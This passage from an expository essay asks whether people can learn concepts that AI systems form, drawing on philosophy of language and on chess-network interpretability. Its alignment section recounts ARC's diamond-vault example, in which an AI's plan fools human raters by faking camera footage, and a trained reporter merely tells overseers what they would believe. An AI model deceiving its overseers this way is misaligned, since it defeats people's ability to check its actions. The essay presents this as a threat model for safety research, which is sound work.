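4. Therefore conceptual engineering does not work for many of the words it aims at.

Cappelen accepts the first two premises and rejects the third. He thinks the processes behind changes in meaning are too messy for anyone to understand or steer, but that people will and should keep trying. Koch finds this hard to accept because it makes little sense to tell people to do something they cannot control. He rejects the second premise instead. He argues that a community can change a meaning over a long period even though no individual can do so at will, much as people acting together can affect climate change although no one person can halt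 it.

Gareth Evans's example of "Madagascar" shows that meanings do change. The name once referred to part of the African mainland, until Marco Polo applied it to the island by mistake and others followed him. This supports Koch's claim that later use can override a word's origin, but it's weak evidence that people can control what words mean, because Marco Polo didn't intend to change anything. The vote on "planet" is better evidence, because an organised body with recognised authority chose a definition and textbooks adopted it.

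Chalmers thinks externalism matters less than Cappelen supposes. If everyone used "marriage" to include same-sex couples, it would make little practical difference if some historical fact meant the word still excluded them. He thinks getting other people to use a word in a new way is much harder, and reports that his own attempts have failed far more often than they have succeeded. Cappelen later acknowledged, in *Conceptual Engineering, Topics, Metasemantics, and Lack of Control*, that replying to his critics had helped him see the limitations of his view.

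One person can still learn a machine's concept. A chess player can learn a new idea without changing English, just as a student can learn what supervenience is while everyone else ignores it. Control becomes a problem when a whole profession or the public needs to discuss the machine's claims, because everyone then has to use the new word in the same way.

### Stating a claim with a half-understood word

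More encouragingly, externalism also implies that people can talk about things they barely understand. The American philosopher Hilary Putnam admitted in "The Meaning of 'Meaning'" (1975) that he could not tell an elm from a beech. He still referred to elms when he said "elm", because he shared the word with English speakers who could tell the difference. Likewise, many people buy gold rings, but few know how to test whether a metal is gold. Putnam called this reliance on other speakers the division of linguistic labour.

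Tyler Burge extended the point from words to thoughts in "Individualism and the Mental" (1979). He imagined a man who has had arthritis for years and knows a good deal about it. The man tells his doctor he fears the arthritis has spread to his thigh. The doctor explains that this is impossible, because arthritis is an inflammation of the joints, and the man accepts the correction. He evidently had a false belief about arthritis, so he could think about it even though he misunderstood what it is.

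Burge then imagined the same man, with the same body and private history, in a community where "arthritis" also covers ailments of the thigh. His fear might be correct there. Since nothing inside him differs between the two stories, Burge concluded that what a person believes depends partly on how the people around them use words.

If Burge is right, people may be able to state and believe claims that use a machine's concept as soon as the concept has a name. Suppose researchers find a pattern in a chess network that no player recognises, and call it "K". A player who is told that a position is K can repeat this and believe it. If the network tracks some feature of chess positions, the belief may be true. The player can also reason with it a little. If White usually wins K positions, they have a reason to prefer White.

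The claim is still not expressible in the full sense, because the player can state it but does not grasp it. Burge's patient, by contrast, already knew that arthritis is painful and that he had it in his wrists and fingers, and his doctor could correct his mistake in one sentence made of words he understood. Nobody could explain K to the player this way. The experts in Putnam's cases can also check each other's judgements, whereas only the network can identify K positions. If a fault made it mislabel them, the player could not notice. A second network could provide a check, but only if it had learned the same pattern independently.

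Burge's second story suggests another difficulty. If "K" means whatever pattern the network responds to, retraining the network might change what the player believes without the player noticing.

Deference may still help people start learning, as the memorised list of number words helps children in Carey's account. A player who defers to the network about K at least has something definite to learn, and can be right or wrong about it while learning it.

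### Could an AI system's contents be alien?

The story of K assumes that a pattern in a network can mean something. Cappelen and Josh Dever defended a similar assumption in *Making AI Intelligible* (2021). Their main example is SmartCredit, an imaginary neural network that scores loan applicants. They ask what could make its output a claim about someone's credit risk when nothing inside the network looks like a human thought about credit. Externalists can answer that what the output means depends partly on what the network's makers trained it to do and on how people use its scores. Cappelen and Dever add that philosophers developed their theories of meaning by studying humans, and should remove the parts specific to humans before applying them to machines.

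If they are right, a system with strange inner workings may still have familiar contents. A network and a bank clerk could both represent credit risk, though by entirely different means. But the same reasoning leaves room for contents that no human shares, since training might tie a network's output to a feature of the world that people have never singled out. In "AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics", Cappelen and Dever consider this possibility and a second one, that what gives an AI system's states their content differs from what gives human words theirs. In that case, researchers could know every detail of a network and still misinterpret it by applying the wrong theory of content.

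Their *Going Whole Hog* (2025) goes further and argues that systems like ChatGPT have beliefs, desires and intentions. It starts from everyday observations, such as that these systems answer questions, and infers that they must therefore know things. The book ends by speculating about whether such systems have contents beyond human conceptual schemes. Davidson would ask why we should count an output as a claim if nobody can translate it. An externalist could reply that the output reliably tracks some feature of the world and that training selected it for doing so.

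Other researchers doubt that language models mean anything by their words. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in 2020 that a system trained only on text cannot learn what the text is about. Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen replied in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (2024) that a model's words may refer because they come from people who used them to refer, much as Putnam's "elm" does. This is a reasonable defence of the model's English, but it does not extend to concepts that a network forms for itself, because no community of speakers has used them.

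The content of those concepts would have to come from the network's training and function, and theories of that kind have long had trouble determining exactly what a representation represents. A frog snaps at flies, but also at small dark pellets. Philosophers have argued for decades about whether the signal in its brain represents flies, food or small dark moving things, since each description fits what evolution selected for. Similarly, K might represent some feature of the pawn structure, or only positions from which this particular network tends to win. Learning the first would teach a player something about chess, but the second might be of no use to anyone who plays differently from the network.

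## Arguments from alignment theory on whether human understanding can keep pace

Alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems do what people want, became interested in concepts that people lack because they need some way to find out what a system's plans would do if people can't follow them. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) ask whether people could learn enough to keep up with such systems, and conclude that nobody should count on it. They argue through a game in which a "builder" proposes a way to train a trustworthy system and a "breaker" describes a situation in which it would fail.

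### The diamond and the camera

In their main example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault. Part of the system, the predictor, takes a proposed sequence of actions and predicts what the vault's camera would show afterwards. People rate the predicted footage, and the system carries out a sequence whose footage they rate highly. Most sequences are too complicated for people to follow. One might let a thief take the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the camera, and the footage would look perfect.

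To predict that footage correctly, the predictor must in some sense have computed that the diamond would be gone. Christiano and colleagues want to train a "reporter", an extra part of the network that uses the predictor's internal workings to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?"

To simplify the problem, they suppose that people and the predictor both model the world with a Bayes net, a diagram whose nodes stand for uncertain facts and whose arrows show which facts directly affect which others. A person's net for the vault might have three nodes: whether the diamond is in the room, whether somebody has faked the picture, and whether the video shows a diamond. Arrows run from the first two nodes to the third.

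Suppose the person thinks the diamond has a 90% chance of staying put and the video has a 1% chance of being faked to show a diamond, whatever happens to the real one. The probability that the video shows a diamond is then 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.901. Once the person sees a diamond on the video, their probability that it is there rises to 0.9/0.901, or about 99.9%. If a thief has taken the diamond and faked the video, the person will be almost certain that the diamond is still there.

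The predictor's net might have a node for every point in space, recording what is there, but none for the diamond. An honest reporter, which Christiano and colleagues call the direct translator, would check the points inside the room and answer "yes" only if it found a diamond there. A human simulator would instead work out what a person would conclude from the predicted video and give that answer. The two agree whenever people can tell what happened, and people can mark the answers only in those cases, so training might produce either one.

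People can make the test harder by having one person operate the vault and try to fool the others. The test still doesn't cover attacks that depend on something missing from every human's net, such as an unknown physical effect that corrupts the camera's memory. The builder therefore tries to give people the missing knowledge.

### Science may be the expensive way to learn

The builder's first attempt uses AI assistants to help people learn faster. The assistants would run experiments, propose hypotheses and explain the results. Christiano and colleagues assume for the sake of argument that the assistants are honest. People who came to understand the effect on the camera's memory could then recognise an attack that used it.

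The breaker replies that the predictor learned by gradient descent rather than by doing science. Gradient descent makes many small changes to a network's parameters, each chosen to reduce its errors. Nobody has to understand these changes, whereas scientists improve their picture of the world in steps they can follow. There is no obvious reason the two processes should need the same effort to reach the same knowledge. Christiano and colleagues ask the reader to imagine a future version of AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes. A model that could also explain why a protein folds as it does might take far more computation to train.

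If so, an assistant that could teach people everything the predictor had learned might take more resources to build than the predictor itself. Christiano and colleagues present this as a plausible case but don't claim to have shown it. They allow that a builder might still prove that groups of people doing science can learn anything gradient descent can.

### Searching for the knowledge people should adopt

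The builder's next idea is to let an automated search find the knowledge and then give it to people in a form they can use. This is called imitative generalization. In *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)*, Beth Barnes explains a simplified version that she worked on with Paul Christiano. The search looks for

z* = argmax over z of [ log P(z) + Σ log P(y | x, z) ]

Here z is a candidate piece of knowledge, such as a page of instructions, and P(z) is how plausible people find it. The sum runs over examples x whose correct answers y are known. P(y | x, z) is the probability a person would assign to the correct answer if they assumed z was true. Since people could not judge millions of candidates, researchers would train models to imitate their judgements. People would then use the highest-scoring candidate, z*, to answer new questions. In the vault example, z is a change to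 the human Bayes net, and the examples x are videos that people have to predict.

Barnes illustrates the method with photographs of dogs in which every husky happens to stand on snow. A network might learn that white pixels at the bottom of a picture mean "husky", and then fail on a husky standing on grass. Suppose people can use either of two instructions, one describing a husky as a fluffy, wolf-like dog and the other describing white pixels, and that with either one they give the correct answer a probability of 0.9 on each of 100 photographs. The natural logarithms of those probabilities sum to −10.5 for both instructions. If people give the wolf-like description a prior probability of 1 in 100 and the white-pixel description 1 in 10,000, adding the logarithms of the priors brings the totals to −15.1 and −19.7. The search picks the wolf-like description because people find it more plausible.

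But an implausible candidate can win if it is accurate enough. A third candidate might be a mass of numerical rules that people can apply only with a computer and to which they give a prior of one in a million. If it raises their probability for the correct answer to 0.99, its total is −14.8, and it wins. More photographs would increase its lead.

### A better model with no diamond in it

The breaker's objection to imitative generalization is ontology mismatch. The builder hopes that the search will add to the human net, perhaps with better nodes for transistors, and leave the nodes for "diamond" and "robber" unchanged. But the net that predicts best might have no nodes for diamonds or robbers. People who adopted it would predict the video very well but might not know how to use it to tell whether the diamond was in the room. Christiano and colleagues add that it could be worse if the net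 kept a node's old name but changed its meaning, because people might not notice the change.

They describe several ways this could happen. A machine might represent the world as atoms where people think of solid objects. They consider such a clean difference in physics unlikely. It might also use higher-level ideas than ours, for example by predicting the course of a society from principles that don't refer to what any individual believes or wants. They worry most about messy mismatches, in which a network's workings track something real but nobody has the words to describe them.

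Christiano and colleagues suggest that people might still come to understand such a net, even if they could not have discovered it by themselves, because they can study how it makes its predictions. They compare this to receiving the code of a simulation of our universe, together with a program that turns it into video. Working out the rules unaided might have taken people tens of thousands of years. With the running code, they might find the parts that correspond to everyday things in perhaps a few years, and their understanding might "click into place".

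This is a reasonable hope, since students regularly learn in a year what took centuries to discover. But it doesn't satisfy Christiano and colleagues, who want to know how people would recognise the right correspondence for any net they might receive. A human simulator's answers would also seem right to people, so a feeling that everything fits is not enough. They want a procedure that people could complete in principle, though they don't expect anyone to have time to carry it all out, so that they can use it to define what a reporter should learn.

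### How much depends on "worst case" and "competitive"

The argument sets two demanding standards. A method must work in the worst case, so Christiano and colleagues reject it once they can describe one coherent situation in which it fails, however unlikely. It must also be competitive, using only a little more computation than training the same system without the safeguard. They fear that otherwise somebody would have a strong incentive to build the riskier system.

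The case against AI-assisted science depends heavily on assuming the worst case and on assuming that people won't use far more resources for explanations than for predictions. If they were willing to use a hundred times as many, the extra resources needed for explanations would not by themselves be an obstacle. Outside the worst case, how many resources an explanation takes is an empirical question, and the answer may differ between chess, medicine and protein folding. The ontology mismatch argument depends less on resources, but it requires the best model to lack familiar parts. Christiano and colleagues thought this was possible for the language models of 2021, but they also found more optimistic accounts plausible. Christiano put the chance that a solution exists for the worst case at about 50%.

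These arguments give good reasons not to rely on human understanding keeping pace, but much weaker reasons to expect it to fall behind. Their standards also suit safety better than education, because in the diamond example a single undetected theft is a complete failure, whereas a person benefits from learning even one of a machine's thousand unfamiliar concepts.

Their own plan does not require people to learn new concepts. They want truthful answers to what they call narrow questions, which people already understand and which have clear answers. Their example is a society that blames the flu on miasma, or bad air. If ten guests fell ill with flu after a party, the plan would have an AI system say that miasma was present, but not if somebody had poisoned them. The system would not have to explain viruses. Such answers could protect people from a poisoner, but would not give them a reason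 to wash their hands.

In the discussion below ARC's announcement of the report, Mark Xu said one reason for this modest aim was that the world might become strange much faster than people can understand it. He hoped that narrow questions could help people keep their immediate surroundings understandable while they thought about the rest. This would give them more time to learn the new concepts, but they would still have to learn them before they could judge claims that use them.

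### Wentworth's case for shared concepts

The alignment researcher John Wentworth has a more hopeful view of ontology mismatch. His natural abstraction hypothesis, set out in 2021, has three parts: for most physical systems, a short summary captures everything that matters to things far away; people's ordinary concepts are summaries of this kind; and many different kinds of mind, including artificial ones, will learn roughly the same summaries. In a box of gas, for example, collisions soon scramble the details of how each molecule moves, but the temperature remains. Anything that has to predict how the gas will affect its surroundings therefore has a reason to keep track of temperature.

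Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, prove when one mind's concept must be translatable into another's. They imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂. Each explains the connection between the parts with "latent" variables, which they do not observe directly. Alice can be sure that her latent variable Λ is a function of whatever variables Bob uses if and only if it meets two conditions:

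- Mediation: P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ)
- Redundancy: Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂)

Mediation means that once someone knows Λ, neither part of the world gives them further information about the other. Redundancy means that Alice could work out Λ from either part alone. The temperature of a gas roughly meets both conditions for two separate regions of the gas.

Bob's variables must also satisfy mediation, so they contain all the information that X₁ and X₂ share. By redundancy, Λ is part of that shared information, so Bob's variables determine it, which proves the result. Redundancy is also necessary, because Bob might use a complete record of X₁ as his latent variable. Alice can then be sure that his variable determines Λ only if X₁ alone does, and the same goes for X₂. The theorem also allows for small errors in the conditions, which matters because real concepts rarely meet them exactly.

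If "the diamond is in the room" is a natural concept in this sense, a predictor that meets the conditions can't really discard it, though it may spread the information over millions of nodes. This answers part of the ontology problem. But Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that natural latents do not always exist, and that agents still have to work out which words refer to which latents. Even if a translation exists, it could be far too long for anyone to find, and training might still produce a human simulator.

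The theorem helps less with concepts that only the machine has. If the machine takes Alice's place and a person takes Bob's, a natural concept of the machine's is already a function of the person's own concepts, provided the person meets the theorem's conditions. A natural concept can therefore be out of reach only for someone whose predictions differ from the machine's or whose concepts do not fully explain the connection between X₁ and X₂. People are in this position when a machine outperforms them because it has detected a pattern they missed, so the guarantee does not apply in the case where it would be most useful to them.

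Whether minds converge is an empirical question. Wentworth and Lorell point out that babies learn new words from a handful of examples, so they must already group things much as adults do. Researchers have also found many recognisable concepts inside neural networks, and 2024 work by Huh and colleagues suggests that different modern networks develop similar internal representations. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that convergence is largely the norm.

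However, most of these networks learned from photographs and text that people made, which may be why they share our concepts. AlphaZero's overlap with human chess concepts is better evidence, because the program learned without human data. But researchers found this overlap by looking for human concepts, and such a search cannot show how much of the network is unfamiliar.

Even people who share an environment may have concepts that are hard to translate. The anthropologist Edwin Hutchins described in 1995 how traditional Pacific navigators tracked their progress on a voyage by imagining a third island, apart from the ones they were sailing between, and following its position against the stars. Some Western scholars thought the island was a refuge for emergencies, and the navigators found it very hard to make sense of maps drawn from above. Outsiders eventually understood the method, which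 suggests that such differences can be overcome, but not quickly or automatically.

Chan, Lang and Jenner's *Natural Abstractions* (2023) separates the claim that many systems learn similar abstractions from the claim that a particular mathematical description captures them. The 2025 theorem supports the usefulness of one such description, but it cannot show how often real minds converge. A directory of AI safety research estimates, in its entry *Natural abstractions*, that the equivalent of only one to ten full-time researchers work on the question. So far, the evidence that human and machine concepts overlap substantially is much stronger than the evidence that few concepts lie outside the overlap.

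### Olah's microscope

Chris Olah, one of the founders of modern interpretability research, had earlier suggested a way to learn from whatever lies outside the overlap. In his proposal, known as microscope AI, researchers train a network but never let it act or give advice. They study what it has learned and use the knowledge themselves. Barnes notes that this helps with safety because nobody has to deploy anything like an agent and people can inspect an idea before they rely on it.

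Vision networks provide a small example of people learning from AI. OpenAI's Microscope is a collection of images that show what the neurons in several networks respond to, and according to Barnes, the team that made it learned a lot from it about telling dog breeds apart. This is encouraging, but people had already named and described those breeds, and human eyes are well suited to the task. Barnes finds it much less clear how anyone would convey what a network has learned about protein folding.

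She suggests that imitative generalization could use a similar object, with z consisting of a neural network and written labels for its parts. For example, one neuron might be labelled as a detector for a dog's ears. She imagines a blind person who has to sort photographs of dogs. Written instructions based on individual pixels would be impractically long, but labelled detectors for floppy ears, tails and fluffy coats would make the task manageable. The person could then reason about what makes a dog a husky, while relying on the network to detect whether a photograph shows a fluffy coat. People might learn a machine's concepts in the same partial way, understanding how the concepts fit together but relying on the machine to identify when the simplest ones apply.

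The labels also have to be right. If someone labeled a snow detector "husky", the network's score would not reveal the mistake on photographs in which every husky stands on snow. Someone who inspected the detector carefully might notice that snow alone activates it. Christiano and colleagues doubt that such checks would be enough when a familiar concept corresponds to a very complicated pattern in the network. People can read the structure they hope to find into the network if their interpretation is complicated enough, and they would then be learning a concept that the network does not have.

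## How concepts were extracted from AlphaZero

A program can label chess positions automatically, so researchers can check an interpretation of a chess network against thousands of positions. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, Thomas McGrath and colleagues used such labels to find out which human concepts AlphaZero had learned. They treated a concept as a function that takes a position and returns a number. For the bishop pair, the function returns 1 if the player to move has both a light-squared and a dark-squared bishop, and 0 otherwise. According to their preprint, they wrote 116 functions themselves, including some for pins and forks. They took others from Stockfish 8, whose evaluation rules score things like king safety and mobility.

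AlphaZero's network processes a position in 20 successive layers, each of which outputs 16,384 numbers, called activations. For each concept and layer, McGrath and colleagues fitted a probe, a simple formula that tries to recover the concept's value from the activations:

g(z) = w·z + b

Here z is the list of activations, w is a list of weights and b is a constant. The product w·z is the sum of the activations, each multiplied by its weight. Each probe was fitted on up to 100,000 positions from human games and tested on 30,000 others. A penalty during fitting kept most weights at or near zero.

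A probe might succeed just because the concept is easy to work out from the board, so the researchers also fitted probes to the raw description of the position and to an untrained network. For many concepts these probes did badly, and so did probes of AlphaZero until about 32,000 training steps. After that, accuracy rose quickly over the early layers and levelled off by about the tenth. Training had evidently led the network to compute something close to these concepts, although a probe can't show that the network uses them to choose moves.

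The method could not reveal new concepts because training a probe requires the right answers in advance. Somebody must understand a concept well enough to program it before anyone can look for it. The supply of ready-made functions has also ended. *Stockfish* relied on handwritten evaluation rules until 2020, when a neural network became its main evaluator, according to *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025). That paper, which studies another chess network, still takes its concepts from the 2016 version of *Stockfish*.

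The probes seem to have missed some of what AlphaZero learned. Stockfish's score for threats matched AlphaZero's activations increasingly well early in training, then less well as AlphaZero grew stronger. AlphaZero may have developed a better notion of a threat, or it may have stored the old one in a form that a simple formula cannot extract. McGrath and colleagues also split the activations into recurring patterns without labels, and most of the patterns in later layers remained unexplained.

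### Starting from AlphaZero's preferences

Schut and colleagues, including McGrath, replaced the human labels with AlphaZero's own choices. They selected positions from its games where two versions of the program, 75 Elo points apart, chose different moves. The weaker version came from an earlier point in the same training, so these disagreements probably reflect something the network learned late. They used 3,974 of these positions in their 2023 preprint.

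To decide which layers to search, they fed 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games through the network, did the same with positions from grandmaster games, and calculated the rank of each set of activations, which is the number of independent directions in which the activations vary. At layer 19, the last one in the main body of the network, the rank was 7,857 for the grandmaster games and 8,269 for AlphaZero's. At layer 23, which helps choose moves, the ranks were 6,544 and 6,771. They took the higher ranks for AlphaZero's games as evidence that those games contain concepts that human games lack, and they searched these two layers.

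A 5% difference in rank at layer 19 is suggestive, but rank is a crude measure. A direction need not correspond to anything useful, and human games might contain directions that AlphaZero's lack, despite having fewer overall. The difference might also arise because AlphaZero's games reach a wider variety of positions. Schut and colleagues reply that the raw descriptions of the positions had almost equal ranks, 730 for human games and 728 for AlphaZero's. This is some evidence against that explanation, but two collections of positions can involve the same pieces on the same squares and still combine them very differently.

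### From a plan to a vector

Schut and colleagues looked for concepts that explain a plan, because many chess ideas only become apparent over several moves. In one of their positions, White's queen and rooks are attacking the black king. AlphaZero retreats its queen to c1 and regroups on the other side of the board, whereas most players would capture on h5 and continue the attack. Regrouping is slow, but it is the only way to keep an advantage.

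AlphaZero's search tree contains the line it chose and many that it rated lower. The chosen line may lead to more of something, such as active pieces, or avoid something, such as the loss of a piece. The choice may also be arbitrary, between equally good lines. To exclude arbitrary choices, the researchers ignored pairs of lines that the search rated about the same. In the preprint, the two ratings had to differ by at least 0.20 on AlphaZero's scale from −1 to +1.

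They then looked for a vector v, with one number for each activation in the layer, that solves this problem:

minimise ‖v‖₁ subject to v·zₜ⁺ ≥ v·zₜ⁻ for every t up to T

Here zₜ⁺ is the activations after t moves of the chosen line, and zₜ⁻ is the activations after t moves of an inferior line. In the preprint, the depth T is 5 or 10 moves, counting each side's moves separately. If v·z measures how strongly a concept is present, the concept must be at least as strong in the chosen line as in the inferior one at every step. If the plan avoids the concept, the inequality is reversed. The L1 norm, ‖v‖₁, is the sum of the absolute values of the numbers in v. Minimising it tends to make most of those numbers exactly zero, which helps keep irrelevant information out of the vector.

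A vector of zeros satisfies every inequality as written but is useless as a solution, so a worked example needs a margin. Suppose the chosen line must score at least 1 higher at each step, the layer has only three activations, and the search tree contains two inferior lines. The second inferior line leaves the chosen line only at the second move, so it provides a single comparison.

| Comparison | Chosen line | Inferior line | Difference |
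|---|---|---|---|
| First inferior line, after one move | (3, 1, 2) | (1, 2, 2) | (2, −1, 0) |
| First inferior line, after two moves | (4, 3, 1) | (1, 1, 2) | (3, 2, −1) |
| Second inferior line, after two moves | (4, 3, 1) | (4, 1, 0) | (0, 2, 1) |

With only the first inferior line, v = (v₁, v₂, v₃) has to satisfy two conditions:

2v₁ − v₂ ≥ 1

3v₁ + 2v₂ − v₃ ≥ 1

The vector (1, 1, 0) satisfies both and has a norm of 2. But (0.5, 0, 0) also satisfies both and has a norm of 0.5, the smallest possible. On this evidence, the first activation alone explains why AlphaZero preferred its line.

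The second inferior line adds the condition 2v₂ + v₃ ≥ 1, which (0.5, 0, 0) does not satisfy. The best vector is now (0.75, 0.5, 0), with a norm of 1.25, so it also uses the second activation. Schut and colleagues likewise added inferior lines that branch off at later moves, hoping to rule out vectors that fit by accident or mix several ideas.

In the real problem, a vector can far more easily satisfy the inequalities by accident. Comparing the chosen line with one inferior line over ten moves gives about ten inequalities, while a vector at layer 19 has 16,384 numbers to adjust. Some direction will therefore nearly always separate the two lines, whether or not it means anything in other positions. Schut and colleagues accept that many of their vectors represented familiar concepts or applied to a single position, so their results depend heavily on how they filtered the vectors.

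### Teaching another network first

Their first filter tests whether a concept can be taught to another network. For each vector, they searched for other positions in which AlphaZero's chosen line satisfied the same inequalities. These positions are the concept's prototypes, which they split at random into a teaching set and a test set.

The student has to understand chess but not the concept, so they used earlier versions of AlphaZero's own network. For each concept, they chose the latest version that picked the same best move as the teacher in fewer than 20% of the test positions. They then trained it to reduce this loss over the teaching positions:

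loss = Σ KL(πₜ(x), πₛ(x))

In this formula, πₜ(x) and πₛ(x) are the probabilities that the teacher and student give to each move in position x. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two sets of probabilities match and grows as they differ more. If the teacher gives two moves 80% and 20% and the student gives them 20% and 80%, the divergence is about 0.83. It falls to about 0.19 if the student gives each move 50%. After training, Schut and colleagues counted how often the student and teacher agreed on the best move in the test positions.

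Any lesson from a stronger player might help, so the researchers also trained students on random positions from AlphaZero's games. These students improved much less. One student trained on the concept was a version of AlphaZero from 16,000 steps into its training. After 50 passes through a small set of prototypes, it reached a level on the concept's test positions that would have taken 10,000 to 250,000 steps of self-play. It had not seen the test positions before, so it could not have done this by memorising the prototypes.

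However, students trained on prototypes also did better than students trained on random positions when both were tested on random positions. The benefit therefore came partly from the concept and partly from the prototypes being instructive chess positions in general.

This stage removed 97.6% of the vectors. Schut and colleagues attribute the figure to their rule that the student must be a version that agrees with the teacher less than 20% of the time. It is therefore unclear how many vectors they discarded because a student trained on the prototypes did not learn from them.

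### Measuring novelty

A teachable concept may still be one that every grandmaster knows. To test for novelty, Schut and colleagues asked whether they could reconstruct a vector better from AlphaZero's games or from human ones. They fed both sets of games through AlphaZero's network and used singular value decomposition, a standard technique from linear algebra, to find the main directions in each set of activations. The novelty score compares how much of v is left over when they combine k directions from each set as well as possible:

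novelty = min ‖v − Σ βᵢuᵢʰ‖² − min ‖v − Σ γᵢuᵢᵃ‖²

The uᵢʰ are directions from human games, the uᵢᵃ are directions from AlphaZero's games, and β and γ are the best weights for combining them. The score is positive when the directions from AlphaZero's games give the smaller error.

Take the vector (0.75, 0.5, 0) from the worked example, and suppose k is 1. If the main direction in human games is (1, 0, 0), the best reconstruction is (0.75, 0, 0), with a squared error of 0.25. If the main direction in AlphaZero's games is (0.6, 0.8, 0), the best reconstruction is (0.51, 0.68, 0), with a squared error of 0.09, so the novelty score is 0.25 − 0.09 = 0.16.

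Schut and colleagues kept a concept only if its score was positive for every value of k they tried. This removed 27.1% of the concepts that survived the first filter. Together, the two filters left about 17 of every thousand vectors.

To get some idea of what a surviving concept meant, the researchers drew a graph connecting it to concepts that people had already labelled. A stronger connection indicated that two concepts were closely related and often occurred together. One concept, for example, was connected to the amount of space White controls and to recapturing pieces. These connections can help a player begin to understand a concept, but they describe it through related human concepts and leave out whatever makes it different from them.

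### Known concepts as a check

New concepts have no labels to check against, so Schut and colleagues first tested their method on concepts that had them. According to the preprint, they found vectors at layer 19 and checked whether the required inequalities held in positions they had not used to find the vectors. The inequalities held in 99% of the test data for concepts about which pieces are on the board, 76% for concepts from Stockfish's evaluation, and 92% for themes from strategic puzzles. About ten examples were often enough to find a good vector.

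The result for strategic puzzles is encouraging because these themes are closest to the plans the team wanted to explain. With Stockfish's concepts, the inequalities failed about a quarter of the time, so the method can miss a good deal even when researchers know what they're looking for. The checks also don't measure how often the method produces plausible but meaningless concepts when no label exists, and only the filters guard against those.

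### What the method assumes

The method assumes that each concept corresponds to a straight direction in the network's activations. Researchers have found many human concepts this way in many networks, but mostly with tools that can detect only such directions. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) examined a different network, which plays at grandmaster level without search. They detected concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy in its early layers, but only 50–65% in deeper ones, which they describe as drifting towards "alien representations". The deeper layers may have replaced the human concepts with others or encoded the same concepts in a more complicated way. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that their method would miss any concept that is not a straight direction.

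They also assume that one concept explains each plan, and say that this may be wrong. A queen retreat might make the king safer, free a rook and prepare an attack, and a single vector would blend all three. The mathematics also doesn't distinguish between pursuing one thing and avoiding its opposite. Reversing the inequality changes the sign of every number in v but leaves the norm the same, so choosing between the two explanations requires other information.

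AlphaZero always chooses the line it rates more highly, so a vector that only tracked its overall estimate of its chances would also satisfy the inequalities. The comparison with random positions helps rule out such a vector. Almost any position could serve as its prototype, so students should learn little more from its prototypes than from random positions. The comparison doesn't rule it out completely, because the students also improved in general.

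Novelty also has a narrow meaning here. A concept counts as novel if its vector fits directions in AlphaZero's network derived from AlphaZero's games better than directions derived from human games. Grandmasters may know an idea but rarely play it, perhaps because it is too risky against an opponent with an hour on the clock. The test is also somewhat biased toward finding novelty, since the vectors come from AlphaZero's own games and may fit directions from those games better for that reason alone. It can support a claim that people seldom play in a certain way, but finding out whether they know the concept requires testing people.

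A concept may also reflect one trained network more than chess itself. McGrath and colleagues trained AlphaZero four times and compared how the networks responded to the Ruy Lopez, a common opening in which experts consider two of Black's replies equally good. Two networks gave one reply a probability of around 90%, and the other two gave the other reply a probability nearly as high. Known concepts, however, developed in much the same way in a second training run. Repeating the extraction on several networks would show which new concepts are as stable as the known ones.

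### Other ways into game-playing networks

Outside researchers can't repeat the extraction on AlphaZero, because its code and games are proprietary. Much of the later work uses Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program built on the same principles.

Many of these researchers use sparse autoencoders, which are small networks trained to represent another network's activations as combinations of a few features from a large dictionary. Researchers don't have to name a concept or choose a plan beforehand, because the autoencoder produces thousands of candidate features at once. *Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents* (2024) builds directly on the work of Schut and colleagues. It uses good and bad lines from Leela's search to separate features involved in planning from the rest. The aim is to find new strategic concepts.

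Someone then has to work out what each feature means, commonly by looking at the positions that activate it most strongly. *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) warns that this easily produces illusions. It shows 64 boards from the game Othello that strongly activate one feature, and the pattern is very hard to see. The researchers instead calculated statistics, such as which squares players had just used, over the 2,048 most activating boards out of 1.2 million. Statistics make it harder to see a pattern that isn't there, but someone still has to choose what to count, and an unfamiliar feature might depend on something nobody thought to count.

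Researchers often use human concepts again at this stage. According to *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026), which breaks one of Leela's networks into sparse parts, earlier autoencoders recovered facts about the board, such as where the pieces stand. *Playing Dumb* (2026) applies autoencoders to Maia-2, a network that learned from human games at different skill levels. Each dictionary has 16,384 features, and the researchers kept the versions whose features best matched 93 labelled chess concepts. That choice makes sense for finding features to alter the network's play, but in a search for unknown concepts it would favour the dictionaries whose features most resemble human concepts.

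*Bridging the Gap between Expert and Language Models* (2024) deliberately uses human labels. It extracts vectors for Stockfish 8's concepts from Leela, using 200,000 labelled positions, and has a language model write commentary based on the concepts that matter most in each position. This could help a player see which familiar idea is behind a strong move, but it can't introduce unfamiliar ideas.

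Some directions may store the results of calculation, which would be hard to teach as a concept. McGrath and colleagues examined the probe's worst predictions of Stockfish's overall score and found 12 positions that it scored too favourably for White. In all 12, White could take Black's queen in an exchange already under way. The network had apparently looked ahead to the capture. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025) studies this ability in a version of Leela that takes a single board position as input and proposes moves without any search. The researchers replace some of the network's activations with those from an altered position and check whether its choice of move changes. This tests whether the activations affect the choice, which a probe cannot show because it finds only correlations.

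The most recent approach, from Press and Golubev (2026) in *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs*, has language models compare the continuation after a strong move with the continuation after a weaker one, without using the network's activations. Their method, BinProp, looks for properties that appear in only one continuation and states them in words. They score an explanation by how well its ideas carry over to new positions. Language models that were simply asked for an explanation did poorly, often pointing out superficial features of the board, and BinProp nearly tripled their average score. It also worked on Go, draughts and shogi without adjustment.

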